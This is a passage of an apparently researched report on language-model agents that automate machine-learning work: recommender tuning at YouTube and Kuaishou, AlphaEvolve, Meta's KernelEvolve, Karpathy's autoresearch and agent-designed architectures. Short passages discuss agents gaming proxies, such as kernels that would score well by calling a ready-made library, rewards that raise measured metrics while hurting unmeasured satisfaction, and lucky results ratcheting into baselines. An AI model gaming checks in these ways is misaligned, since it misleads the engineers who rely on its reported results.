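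On the first surface, tuning the reward settings did about as well as adding the new factor, and RMSprop did about as well as the gated layer. These results do not support the researchers' conclusion that structural changes and new reward logic have a larger effect than numerical tuning.

Google does not name either metric, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.05% refers to viewing time, survey answers or something else. The paper omits the length of each test, which matters for a claim about long-term satisfaction.

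*AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a related system on Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos. Its agents tune the weights that combine several models' scores, rather than rewriting the models, and learn directly from live tests. The gains ranged from 0.06% to 3.43%, with the largest in the diversity of the feed. All were statistically significant, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, and the metrics may not be comparable with YouTube's.

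### How the agents compare with engineers

Google compared the agents' launches on the first surface with every launch engineers had made there in the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the human ones on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the surface metric. The paper doesn't give the number of human launches. The agents also worked partly on the optimizer, which had hardly changed in years.

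The comparison covers only successes, and the paper does not report how many live tests failed. Testing many candidates produces some winners by luck. With a margin of error of 0.03 points, like RMSprop's on the YouTube-wide metric, two or three out of 100 useless changes would appear to give a significant gain. The 1.10% gain is about 18 times its standard error, so luck cannot explain it. The gated layer's YouTube-wide gain is only about 2.6 times its standard error, and selection may have inflated it. The online agent also keeps promising tests running and stops weak ones, which can further exaggerate the winners' gains unless the analysis corrects for it.

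*AgentX* (2026) reports that agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, produced 374 ideas in three weeks. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 went into live tests and 10 qualified for a full launch. That is 2.7% of the ideas, compared with 5.1% for engineers, who choose theirs more carefully. The agents made up for this by running more experiments, with each agent worker running 12 at once and each engineer 1.5. Each agent worker added 0.062% per week to the time people spent in the app, 3.7 times as much as an engineer.

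In a separate Kuaishou study, many apparent improvements disappeared in live use. Of 180 new model designs that finished training, 104 beat a simplified version of the company's production model on public data. Kuaishou tested 22 designs live, but only five did better with real users, and two qualified for launch.

Lucky results can also mislead later searches. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this problem in agents at NetEase, which runs a gaming-community app. When a change passed a fixed threshold in a single offline run, it became part of the baseline for the next experiment. If a useless change passes by chance, later changes build on it, and the recorded results improve steadily even if the model does not. Zhang and colleagues call this a ratchet and recommend repeating a run before accepting a change. YouTube's journal may have a milder form of the problem, because it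 lists the lowest losses first and a lucky run can steer later proposals. Live tests limit the damage because they measure each candidate again.

#### Engineer time and cost

YouTube's agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while an engineer's usual workflow allows one to about ten. According to Google, each experiment takes one to about ten hours of engineering time in the usual workflow and none with the agents.

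Zero can only refer to the extra time for one more experiment, because engineers still supply the initial research idea, choose the metrics, set the limits, build the tools, sometimes steer the search, and review the live metrics at the end. *AgenticRecTune* has a similar contradiction. Wu and colleagues write that the system no longer needs human effort, yet its users must review every A/B test before it starts.

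YouTube spent about $20,000 on the language model in six months, or roughly $8 per experiment at 100 experiments a week. This excludes the computers that train and run the candidate models. Training and running a candidate costs the same whether a person or an agent proposed it, so ten times as many experiments raise the total computing cost about tenfold, apart from savings such as the shorter training time.

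### What the agent needs to do well

Google also tested which parts of the offline agent matter. Each version searched for a better optimizer in six separate runs of 70 ideas. The scores are standardised losses, so lower is better:

| Version of the agent | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | −0.84 | −1.70 to −0.01 |
| Only the best 5 past results | −0.72 | −1.49 to 0.05 |
| No instruction to act as an expert | −0.52 | −1.43 to 0.38 |
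| History in order of time, not loss | 0.06 | −0.93 to 1.05 |
| Only the best past result | 0.11 | −0.76 to 0.98 |
| Smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 to 1.05 |
| No history | 1.05 | 0.94 to 1.16 |

The full version clearly beat the one with a smaller language model and the one without any history. Its interval overlaps heavily with those of the other four versions, so six runs are too few to support Google's further claims that the expert role is critical and that the full, sorted history works best. The experiment also covers only the optimizer, where the agent has a fixed loss to lower, so it doesn't show what makes an agent good at designing rewards.

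### Why a new reward is harder to check

If an agent changes only the optimizer or the architecture, a lower loss means that the model predicts the reward better. Losses are no longer comparable once the agent changes the reward itself. For example, clicks are easier to predict than a mixture of clicks and satisfaction, so a model trained only on clicks will have a lower loss without being more useful. A reward that is always 1 would give a loss of zero and teach the model nothing.

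Google therefore scores new rewards with a substitute, such as how well the model's predictions match long watches. But someone still has to decide that long watches are a good sign. The live metrics are also a proxy for satisfaction, so an A/B test can reject a reward that lowers them, but not one that raises them while making people less satisfied in ways nobody measures. If the reward treated time without a tap or click as a sign of low engagement, for instance, it would give less credit to a session spent listening to a concert, even if the person loved it.

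Earlier work on automated reward design mostly avoided this difficulty. Eureka, a system for robotics, used a language model to write rewards and could check them quickly in simulation. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a method in which language models also create the tests and evaluate the results, so people do not have to write a metric for each task. However, an error in the language model's interpretation of the goal may affect both the reward and the test.

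Kuaishou's agents changed a ranking formula to favour videos that people share, save or replay. These actions can show lasting value, but clickbait can provoke them too. The first version multiplied a video's existing score by 1 + βP, where P measures these actions and β is a fixed weight. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, and other measures, including the number of active devices, fell slightly. The agents then replaced P with max(P − τ, 0), so that only videos with P above a threshold τ received a boost. They also varied β with how active a person was and switched to a base score aimed at watch time. With this version, watch time rose by 0.071%.

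The threshold that *AgentX* describes as a quality gate removes the videos with the fewest shares and replays, but successful clickbait has many of both. The new base score may also explain much of the gain, since it targets what the test measured. The live test shows that people watched slightly more, but it does not show that the agents had learned to tell good videos from clickbait.

Explicit limits on other metrics give some protection, but how much depends on how a company enforces them. The prompt template for YouTube's agent includes an instruction that an unnamed metric must not rise by more than 1%. The language model cannot measure the live effect of its proposal at that stage, so the live test and the people who review it provide the real check. At NetEase, ordinary software is meant to reject any candidate that harms a protected metric in offline tests, however well it scores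 on the main metric, although the surviving records cover only some of these checks.

Meta's engineers kept control of the main objective when Li and colleagues used agents to improve search suggestions. The agents could change how much each kind of behaviour counted during training, but not the score used to judge whether a new model was better.

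## Searching for faster code and circuits with AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve

Nobody could directly check the reward that YouTube's agents worked with. It is much easier to measure how fast new code runs and to check that it gives the same answers as the old code. Google and Meta therefore also use language models to search for faster ways to train and run a model without changing its design. Most of this work concerns kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip.

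### AlphaEvolve's loop

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model writes the changes. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

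1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier ones, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
3. Apply the diff that the language model returns, which produces a new program.
4. Run the evaluation function on the new program.
5. Store the program and its scores in the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as introducing variation and the evaluation function as measuring fitness. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps programs that work in different ways, so that the search explores more than one idea. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones. New programs must pass easy tests before they go on to harder ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals per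 problem, compared with millions for its predecessor, FunSearch, so it can use about 100 hours of computing on each proposal.

Novikov and colleagues tested whether the database helped on two mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve did worse when the language model had to start from the same initial program every time. They did not repeat this comparison on Google's own code. Gideoni and colleagues later found that simple baselines can match such evolutionary systems.

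### Why code with a reliable test suits this method

A language model often proposes code that is wrong or slow, but with a reliable test, a bad proposal wastes only the computing time needed to reject it. Engineers can check a new kernel's output against the existing version's and time it on the chip that will run it. This measures its speed directly, whereas researchers searching for architectures have to estimate the result of a long training run from a short one. The new kernel also performs the same calculations as the old one, apart from rounding, so nobody has to retrain the model that uses it to check whether the model's quality has suffered.

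Engineers can also limit a search to changes that cannot produce a wrong answer. When the search is allowed to rewrite the calculation itself, they have to compare outputs, and no finite set of test inputs covers every case.

The need for an automatic test also rules out many problems. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, expected AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics to stay within the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as code, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Training and running a model involve many such tasks.

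### What Google reported in 2025

#### Matrix multiplication

The best-known result concerns a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A chip has a small amount of fast memory, so the kernel splits large matrices into tiles and works through them one block at a time. Suppose it multiplies two matrices of N × N numbers and computes the result in square tiles of T × T. Each tile of the result needs T rows of one matrix and T columns of the other, and there are (N/T)² tiles, so the chip reads

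(N/T)² × 2TN = 2N³/T numbers.

With N = 4,096 and T = 128, that is about 1.07 billion. Doubling T to 256 halves the number, but a tile that is too big does not fit in the fast memory. The best tile size also depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip.

Engineers can either search for the best tiles again whenever a shape changes, which interrupts their work, or write a rule that picks tiles for any shape, which is difficult. AlphaEvolve searched for such a rule. Google collected the shapes that the kernel's users needed, ran the search on half and tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, so it could not make the results wrong.

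#### Attention

AlphaEvolve also edited an attention kernel for a Transformer that Google runs on GPUs. The kernel's code had already been optimised by a compiler, the software that translates programs into chip instructions, and engineers rarely edit such code by hand. The kernel became 32.5% faster, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The steps that prepare its input and process its output became 15% faster. AlphaEvolve compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google does not report how the changes affected the whole model's speed.

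#### Data-centre scheduling

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can leave a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms lower the score when c and m differ. If a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. Borg ranks the first machine higher, since the second would be left with 72 gigabytes free but only 2 cores.

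Google developed the formula in a simulator built from records of past workloads, tested it on more recent ones and then deployed it everywhere. Measurements after launch showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Google also considered a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, but the formula performed better and engineers could read it.

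#### A circuit for a TPU

In the fourth result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in a later chip. However, the software that turns such a design into logic gates found the same improvement independently, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

### From a 23% faster kernel to 1% off training

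The two figures for matrix multiplication are consistent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its former time, which saves 18.7%. If this saving cut total training time by 1%, the kernel's share of training was

1% / 18.7% ≈ 5.3%.

Google rounds the 1%, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

The general rule is known as Amdahl's law. If a part takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

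time saved overall = f × (1 − 1/s).

The saving cannot exceed f, however large s becomes. The table applies the rule to parts of different sizes. The factor of 17 is the largest Meta reports for a single kernel.

| Part's share of total time | Saved if 1.23 times as fast | Saved if 2 times as fast | Saved if 17 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10.0% | 18.8% | 20% |
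| 60% | 11.2% | 30.0% | 56.5% | 60% |

Which part of a system is made faster can matter more than the size of the speed-up. Doubling the speed of a part that takes 20% of the running time saves about twice as much time as making a part that takes 5% run 17 times as fast.

### AlphaEvolve in regular use

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says AlphaEvolve proposed a counterintuitive and efficient circuit that is now part of the chip. The account does not give the savings in power or area, or indicate whether this is the circuit from 2025.

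Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its general computing systems. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small fast memory; similar work had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and it suggested compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9% less space. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate Google agent for TPU kernels. According to *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026), this agent made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast on average as human-written versions.

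Google began selling general access to AlphaEvolve in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna, which tested nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. This gain is much larger than Google's 1%, but Klarna's search could rewrite the architecture as well as speed up the existing code, and its starting point may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's. Google also chose which customers to quote, so Klarna's result may not be typical.

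### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta's problem differs from Google's because Meta uses more kinds of chip. Its models run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, CPUs and its own MTIA chips, and a kernel written for one may run badly or not at all on another. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write a kernel for a new platform, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

Missing kernels can also force Meta to split a model between servers. Its advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare their input, and if an MTIA chip lacks a kernel for one of them, a separate group of processors has to do the preparation. In one comparison, the split raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

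KernelEvolve, which Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent also uses, automates the writing of kernels. It builds a tree in which each node is one version of a kernel, and scores each version as follows:

score = running time of the standard version / running time of the new kernel,

or 0 if the new kernel gives wrong answers or fails to run. The standard version comes from PyTorch, a widely used programming library. If it takes 0.342 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 0.149, the score is 2.3.

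At each step, the system selects a promising node and gives a language model that node's code, error messages and measurements of what slowed it down. The model can be Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own. The model also receives relevant pages from a library of over 100 documents about the hardware, because public training data contains little about MTIA, Meta's private design. In a 300-step search for a convolution kernel, the best version ran about 3.4 times as fast as the first drafts.

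#### Strong and weak baselines

Meta tested kernels for this convolution on five chips and compared them with two PyTorch versions, the standard routine and a common workaround that uses a better-optimised routine for two-dimensional data.

| Chip | Speed relative to standard routine | Speed relative to workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
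| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

The measured speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. On the MI350, a 2.54-fold speed-up shrinks to 6% when measured against code that a knowledgeable engineer would already use. MTIA gains most, probably because it has fewer well-optimised libraries than the GPUs. The often-quoted range of 1.25 to 17 times therefore reflects the quality of both the old and new code.

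On the H100, the new kernel is faster because it avoids rearranging the data. The standard routine launches five kernels, three of which only change the data's layout, while KernelEvolve's version launches two. It is also specialised for the shapes that Meta's models use. On one much larger shape, it ran at about half the speed of the workaround. Meta therefore checks the input's shape and uses the standard code where the new kernel is slower.

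#### Gains for whole models

Meta reports over 60% higher whole-model throughput for Andromeda, an advertising model, when it serves users on NVIDIA GPUs, and over 25% higher whole-model throughput in training another advertising model on MTIA chips. With 60% higher throughput, each request takes 1/1.6 = 62.5% of its former computing time. By Amdahl's law, the operations that KernelEvolve sped up must have taken at least the other 37.5% of the original time. By the same calculation, 25% higher throughput cuts training time by 20%, far more than the 1% saved at Google.

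Advertising models offer more room for such gains because they contain many unusual operations that standard libraries do not cover. But Meta gives these results for only two models and does not report an average for the hundreds that use KernelEvolve's code.

Results for single kernels can look much better than those for the system around them. One kernel cuts long histories of user activity down to a fixed length. In a test with nine kinds of data, it ran 9.8 times as fast as the old code, but the end-to-end benchmark improved only twofold. If the kernel were always 9.8 times as fast, this operation would have taken about 56% of the original end-to-end time, because 0.56 × (1 − 1/9.8) ≈ 0.50. But that speedup was measured on histories that were already short enough. In tests where the kernel had to shorten several histories, it was only 1.4 to 2 times as fast, which may explain part of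 the difference.

### Who writes the tests and approves the changes

At Google, people chose the four targets, wrote the starting programs and built the evaluation functions. They also decided what AlphaEvolve could change. In scheduling, for example, it could only rank machines that Borg had already found able to run the job. Experts checked the attention kernel and the circuit before Google accepted them. Customers work similarly. An engineering director at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, told Google that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

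KernelEvolve handles more of the testing itself. An engineer at Meta specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal. Each file the system generates contains the new kernel, a PyTorch version for comparison and the code that creates test inputs. Ordinary software then turns this file into a test script. A mistake in the comparison version or a narrow choice of inputs could let a faulty kernel through, so the system's instructions forbid incomplete tests. They also forbid kernels that just call a ready-made library, because these would score well without containing any new code.

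The tests allow small differences, because a kernel that adds numbers in a different order rounds them differently. For the convolution, an output y passes if it is close enough to the PyTorch value r:

|y − r| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0005 × |r|

If r is 2, the new kernel can be off by up to 0.0011. Meta's announcement therefore wrongly describes the check as "bitwise", which would require identical outputs. The announcement calls the final kernel ready for deployment and mentions no human review between the search and the launch.

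### How large the self-improvement loop is

Novikov and colleagues describe the matrix-multiplication result as a case of Gemini optimising its own training. The description is fair because Gemini models wrote the tiling rule, Google uses the rule to train Gemini, and AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger language model. In the same paper, they call the gains so far "moderate" and say each round of this feedback loop takes months.

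A 1% saving adds little to the next round. The kernel does the same calculations as before, so the model becomes more capable only if Google uses the saved time for something else, such as 1% more training. By comparison, the Transformer found by Google's Primer search needed about a quarter of the usual training compute at one model size.

Repeating the search on the same kernel would also save less time each round. After the first improvement, the kernel takes about 4.4% of the shorter training run. A second 23% speed-up would save 0.8%, and even eliminating the kernel's runtime entirely would save only 4.4%. To keep saving 1% per round, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding new targets. If it saved 1% every three months, training time would fall by about 8% in two years, since 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

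The time saved for engineers may be worth more. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel from several months to days, though the announcement gives the starting point as weeks. Either saving would help most when a new chip arrives and many kernels need work at once. Neither figure shows how much faster Google's research as a whole became.

At Meta, the loop is less direct because KernelEvolve mostly speeds up advertising models, which do not write code. One exception is Llama, a language model that KernelEvolve can use to write kernels. KernelEvolve made one version of Llama's attention 4.6 times as fast as the PyTorch baseline. Meta also trains smaller language models on the records of past searches, rewarding them for the measured speed of the kernels they write. It expects better models to write better kernels, and the records of that work to improve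 the next models, but it has not published how much each round helps.

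## Agents that run their own training experiments

AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve mostly speed up a model's code without changing the model. An agent can also experiment with training by changing a small model's layers, settings or optimizer and checking whether the result improves. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, a simple agent of this kind that drew wide attention.

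### Karpathy's autoresearch

The agent edits a program that trains a small language model. The program has only 630 lines, as Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop*, while the code that trains a leading model is vastly longer. A text file, written by a person, tells the agent what to try, what to leave alone and when to stop. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. Read the program and the results so far.
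2. Make a change to the program.
3. Train the model for five minutes.
4. Measure its loss on validation text.
5. Keep the change if the loss has fallen, and undo it if not.

As in Google's Primer search, the budget is fixed, so a change that slows down each training step can still win.

In one night the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the loss by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. Karpathy then ran a private version for two days on a 12-layer model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He applied all of them to a 24-layer model in nanochat, his open project for training small language models. The project tracks the shortest time eight H100 GPUs have taken to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The agent's changes cut that time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

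According to Karpathy's notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the new run used the same launch command as the previous record, except that it trained on 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5. That 8.4% reduction in tokens accounts for most of the time saved. The rest came from processing each token about 3% faster.

The notes also show that the gain was not luck. Seven identical runs of the old version scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs of the new version averaged 0.269, above the best of those seven. Validation loss improved only slightly, from 0.71854 to 0.71808, which is why Karpathy did not shorten the training further.

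A person had recently found a bigger improvement. The record fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because a contributor suggested ClimbMix, a training dataset that NVIDIA built with its CLIMB method. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. The published version of autoresearch does not let the agent change the data, so the agent could not have found this improvement.

#### What the agent kept

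Blockchain News lists several of the changes from Karpathy's post:

- a multiplier that sharpens attention, so that each token draws more on a few others and less on the rest
- a wider window for the layers that cover only recent tokens
- regularization, which discourages extreme weights, for embeddings used in the attention layers
- new values for how quickly the optimizer's running averages forget old gradients
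- a different schedule for weight decay, the pull of the weights towards zero
- different starting weights.

The multiplier is a small change to the architecture, but most of the other changes adjust existing settings. Critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML. He replied that older NAS was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

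The critics were right about most of the first results, and Karpathy has acknowledged that the agent tends towards tuning when its instructions are general. In a second round, the agent still relied on him to tell it where to look for ideas, and he pointed it to another open project that trains small models quickly. The agent again did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote code for a new gate and a new skip connection, and the record fell to 1.65 hours.

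### Competing for training records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a target loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code, so researchers can compare agents with a long series of human improvements.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 successive improvements that people had made to training speed. The best agents recovered less than half of the speed-up.

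A year later, agents were setting records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The agents could change only the optimizer, its schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. Claude Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. This 2% improvement took the two agents about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported records on three benchmarks, including one for training small models quickly.

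These results show rapid progress, but the tasks differ. An agent reproducing a particular improvement must get that one idea to work, while an agent trying to set a record can use any small gain it finds. It can also fail thousands of times and still succeed, because the contest gives each run a clear score.

### Claims of new architectures

Two research teams claim that agents have gone further and designed new kinds of layer. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searched for better linear attention. Language models proposed each design, wrote its code, trained a small model with it and analysed the result. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, and Liu and colleagues counted 106 of the designs as state of the art.

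The title refers to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go with moves that experts had not expected. The comparison drew criticism, and the evidence for it is weak. The designs were the best among linear-attention models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and rankings at that size often change when models are scaled up. During the search, part of each candidate's score was a language model's rating of the design rather than a measurement.

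Liu and colleagues also describe a scaling law for discovery, because the number of designs that beat the baseline grew in proportion to the compute they used. Any method with a steady success rate would show the same growth. If 6% of candidates beat the baseline, 1,000 experiments yield 60 winners and 2,000 yield 120, even if no design in the second thousand is better than the best in the first. The count also doesn't show whether random changes to the same baseline would have done as well.

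#### An agent inside the training run

Like nearly all architecture search, ASI-Arch fixes a network's design before training it. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026) describes an agent that changes a network during training. The agent reads the network's internal data, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes the training data, the loss, the optimizer or the architecture.

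The agent's most unusual step is to write short programs and insert them into the network as extra layers, which doubleAI calls code layers. Gradient descent then trains the rest of the network, including how much it relies on each program. The agent decides where to add a layer using a measure it devised itself, the "phantom gradient", which estimates where the network lacks a calculation it needs. It ranks several candidate programs by this measure and adds the best one.

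The clearest result comes from CLRS-Text, a set of problems that require a model to carry out textbook algorithms. An ordinary Transformer solved problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at sizes in between, even after training for twice as long, so the failure wasn't just due to too little training. Code layers raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. But exact programs are naturally suited to these problems, so the gain may be much smaller on ordinary text.

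DoubleAI also let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese language model, act as the agent working on itself. With a code layer that reads the model's internal data, its accuracy on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, rose from 64% to 71%. The competitions have about 60 problems in total, so the gain is about four more correct answers. DoubleAI reported these results itself and calls them early.

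### Whether architecture or tuning brings the gain

Three studies tried to separate the effect of architecture from that of tuning.

#### 10,469 experiments on dashcam video

The largest study, *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, gave two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27 days and up to 16 H100 GPUs to build a model that recognises collisions in dashcam video. Every candidate model used a backbone, a network that others had trained and whose weights stayed frozen, to turn the frames into lists of numbers. A smaller trainable network, the temporal encoder, then tracked how these numbers changed over time.

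The agents could choose from 6 backbones, 5 encoders and 4 ways of combining the encoder's output, which makes 120 architectures. With 3 loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings, there were 108,000 candidates, not counting settings that can take any value in a range, such as the learning rate. The agents saw a list of the best results and recent failures, and each proposed three to five new candidates at a time. Ordinary software then tried variations on the promising ones.

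To compare architecture with tuning, the study calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between architectures:

share = variation between the architectures' averages / total variation.

Suppose architecture A scores 80 and 82 with different settings, and B scores 90 and 92. The overall average is 86, and the squared distances of the four scores from it add up to 36 + 16 + 16 + 36 = 104. Replacing each score with its architecture's average, 81 or 91, gives a sum of 4 × 25 = 100. Architecture therefore accounts for 100/104, or about 96%, of the variation.

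Across 838 of the agents' experiments, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in results. The study concludes that the agents were really searching for architectures. However, the share fell to 50% when each architecture was given equal weight, with ten experiments each. Most of the remaining effect came from the backbone. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. All of the 100 best results used V-JEPA 2, while several of the alternatives were trained only on still images.

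The most important decision was therefore which of six ready-made networks to use. That is a choice of architecture in the study's terms, but it is much closer to choosing a component than to designing one. The share attributed to architecture also depends on how bad the other options are. One backbone scored only 0.556, where guessing would give about 0.5, and including such an option makes architecture look more important without making any search better.

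The agents went beyond the menu at least once, when they joined the outputs of three backbones. The best of more than 50 such designs ranked tenth.

The agents scored higher than random search, but they started the comparison with knowledge that random search lacked. After 50 experiments, their best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. After 100, the agents had not improved and random search had reached 0.975. The agents' experiments were counted only from the last software fix, by which time they had already run more than 7,000 others and knew that V-JEPA 2 worked best. The study also gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project and does not explain how the agents could have reached 0.985 in this comparison.

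Language models repaired 52 of 64 crashes at the first attempt, but people had to find the errors that did not cause a crash. For most of the project, the program ignored the agents' choices about which loss function to use and how to combine the encoder's output. An agent that reads only the scores can spend weeks comparing options that the program never applied. Another error caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on contaminated test data. As people corrected four such errors, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245.

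#### Molecules, proteins and English

Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, used better controls. He adapted autoresearch to three kinds of data: English text, proteins, and SMILES strings, which describe molecules in letters and symbols. The models had about 8.6 million parameters and trained for five minutes on one GPU. For each kind of data he compared four conditions:

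- an agent that could change both architecture and settings
- the same agent with instructions to leave the architecture alone
- random architectures with the original settings
- the original model with no changes.

Each search had about 100 experiments, and Wijaya repeated it three to five times, for a total of 3,106 training runs. The scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Data | Original model | Agent, settings only | Agent, settings and architecture |
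|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.153 | 1.147 | 1.123 |
| SMILES strings | about 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.586 |

On English, tuning accounts for 19% of the full agent's gain and architecture for 81%. This split slightly overstates architecture's share, because it includes gains from settings that the agent tuned to suit a new architecture.

On SMILES strings, the agent did better when it could not change the architecture. Wijaya calls architecture search counterproductive there because it took up experiments that would have been better used for tuning. The tuning-only agent improved significantly faster, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant. On proteins, all conditions ended within 0.3% of one another.

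On English, the full agent did not differ significantly from random architecture search, even though the agent also had the advantage of tuning. With so few repeats, only large differences would be detectable. The five-minute runs are also a weak guide to longer training. When Wijaya trained 20 architectures for both five minutes and two hours, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.54.

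Most of the useful architectural changes were familiar. The agent let all heads in an attention layer share one set of keys and values, an extreme form of grouped-query attention, and replaced squared ReLU with gated layers such as SwiGLU. Wijaya found that all 41 of the agent's innovations transferred to the other kinds of data with less than 1% loss in quality, and concluded that they suit any data of this kind at this size. The 1% threshold is too loose to support that conclusion for proteins, where even the original model was within 0.3% of the best.

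#### Where the language model levels off

AgentNAS gives the strongest evidence that a language model can design architectures. On CIFARTile, where each image combines four small photographs, the language model's first design had an error of 69.6%. Tuning only that design's training settings for 160 evaluations lowered the error to 57.2%. When the language model could also change the architecture, the same number of evaluations lowered the error to 11.2%.

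On three of six tasks, the evolutionary search that follows brought a significant further gain. Jeong and colleagues measured these average errors:

| Task | Language model's best design | After evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Images projected onto a sphere | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| CIFARTile | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Predicting the result of a chess game | 36.6% | 34.6% |

The average got slightly worse on the other three tasks. The evolutionary search used up to 160 extra evaluations, so Jeong and colleagues also tested the language model with as many extra. Switching to evolution did better for several combinations of task and language model, but not all.

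The two methods fail in different ways. A language model tends to write each design from scratch rather than systematically try combinations of parts. In the chess task, two of three language models produced networks without gates, and the evolutionary search added them. But evolutionary search can choose only from the alternatives the language model has written. On a problem about fluid flow, the alternatives Claude Sonnet wrote for the most important layers were nearly identical, so the search had nothing useful to choose. Claude Opus included a different kind of layer, and the search picked it. Weaker language models sometimes wrote alternatives that did not work.

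### How the loop limits the agent

Some of an agent's caution comes from the rules it works under. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent for ten weeks, through about 100 experiments and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent had to improve an unusual image model whose attention connects channels of the image data instead of positions in the image. Standard tricks for image Transformers mostly concern positions, so the agent could not simply copy a known method.

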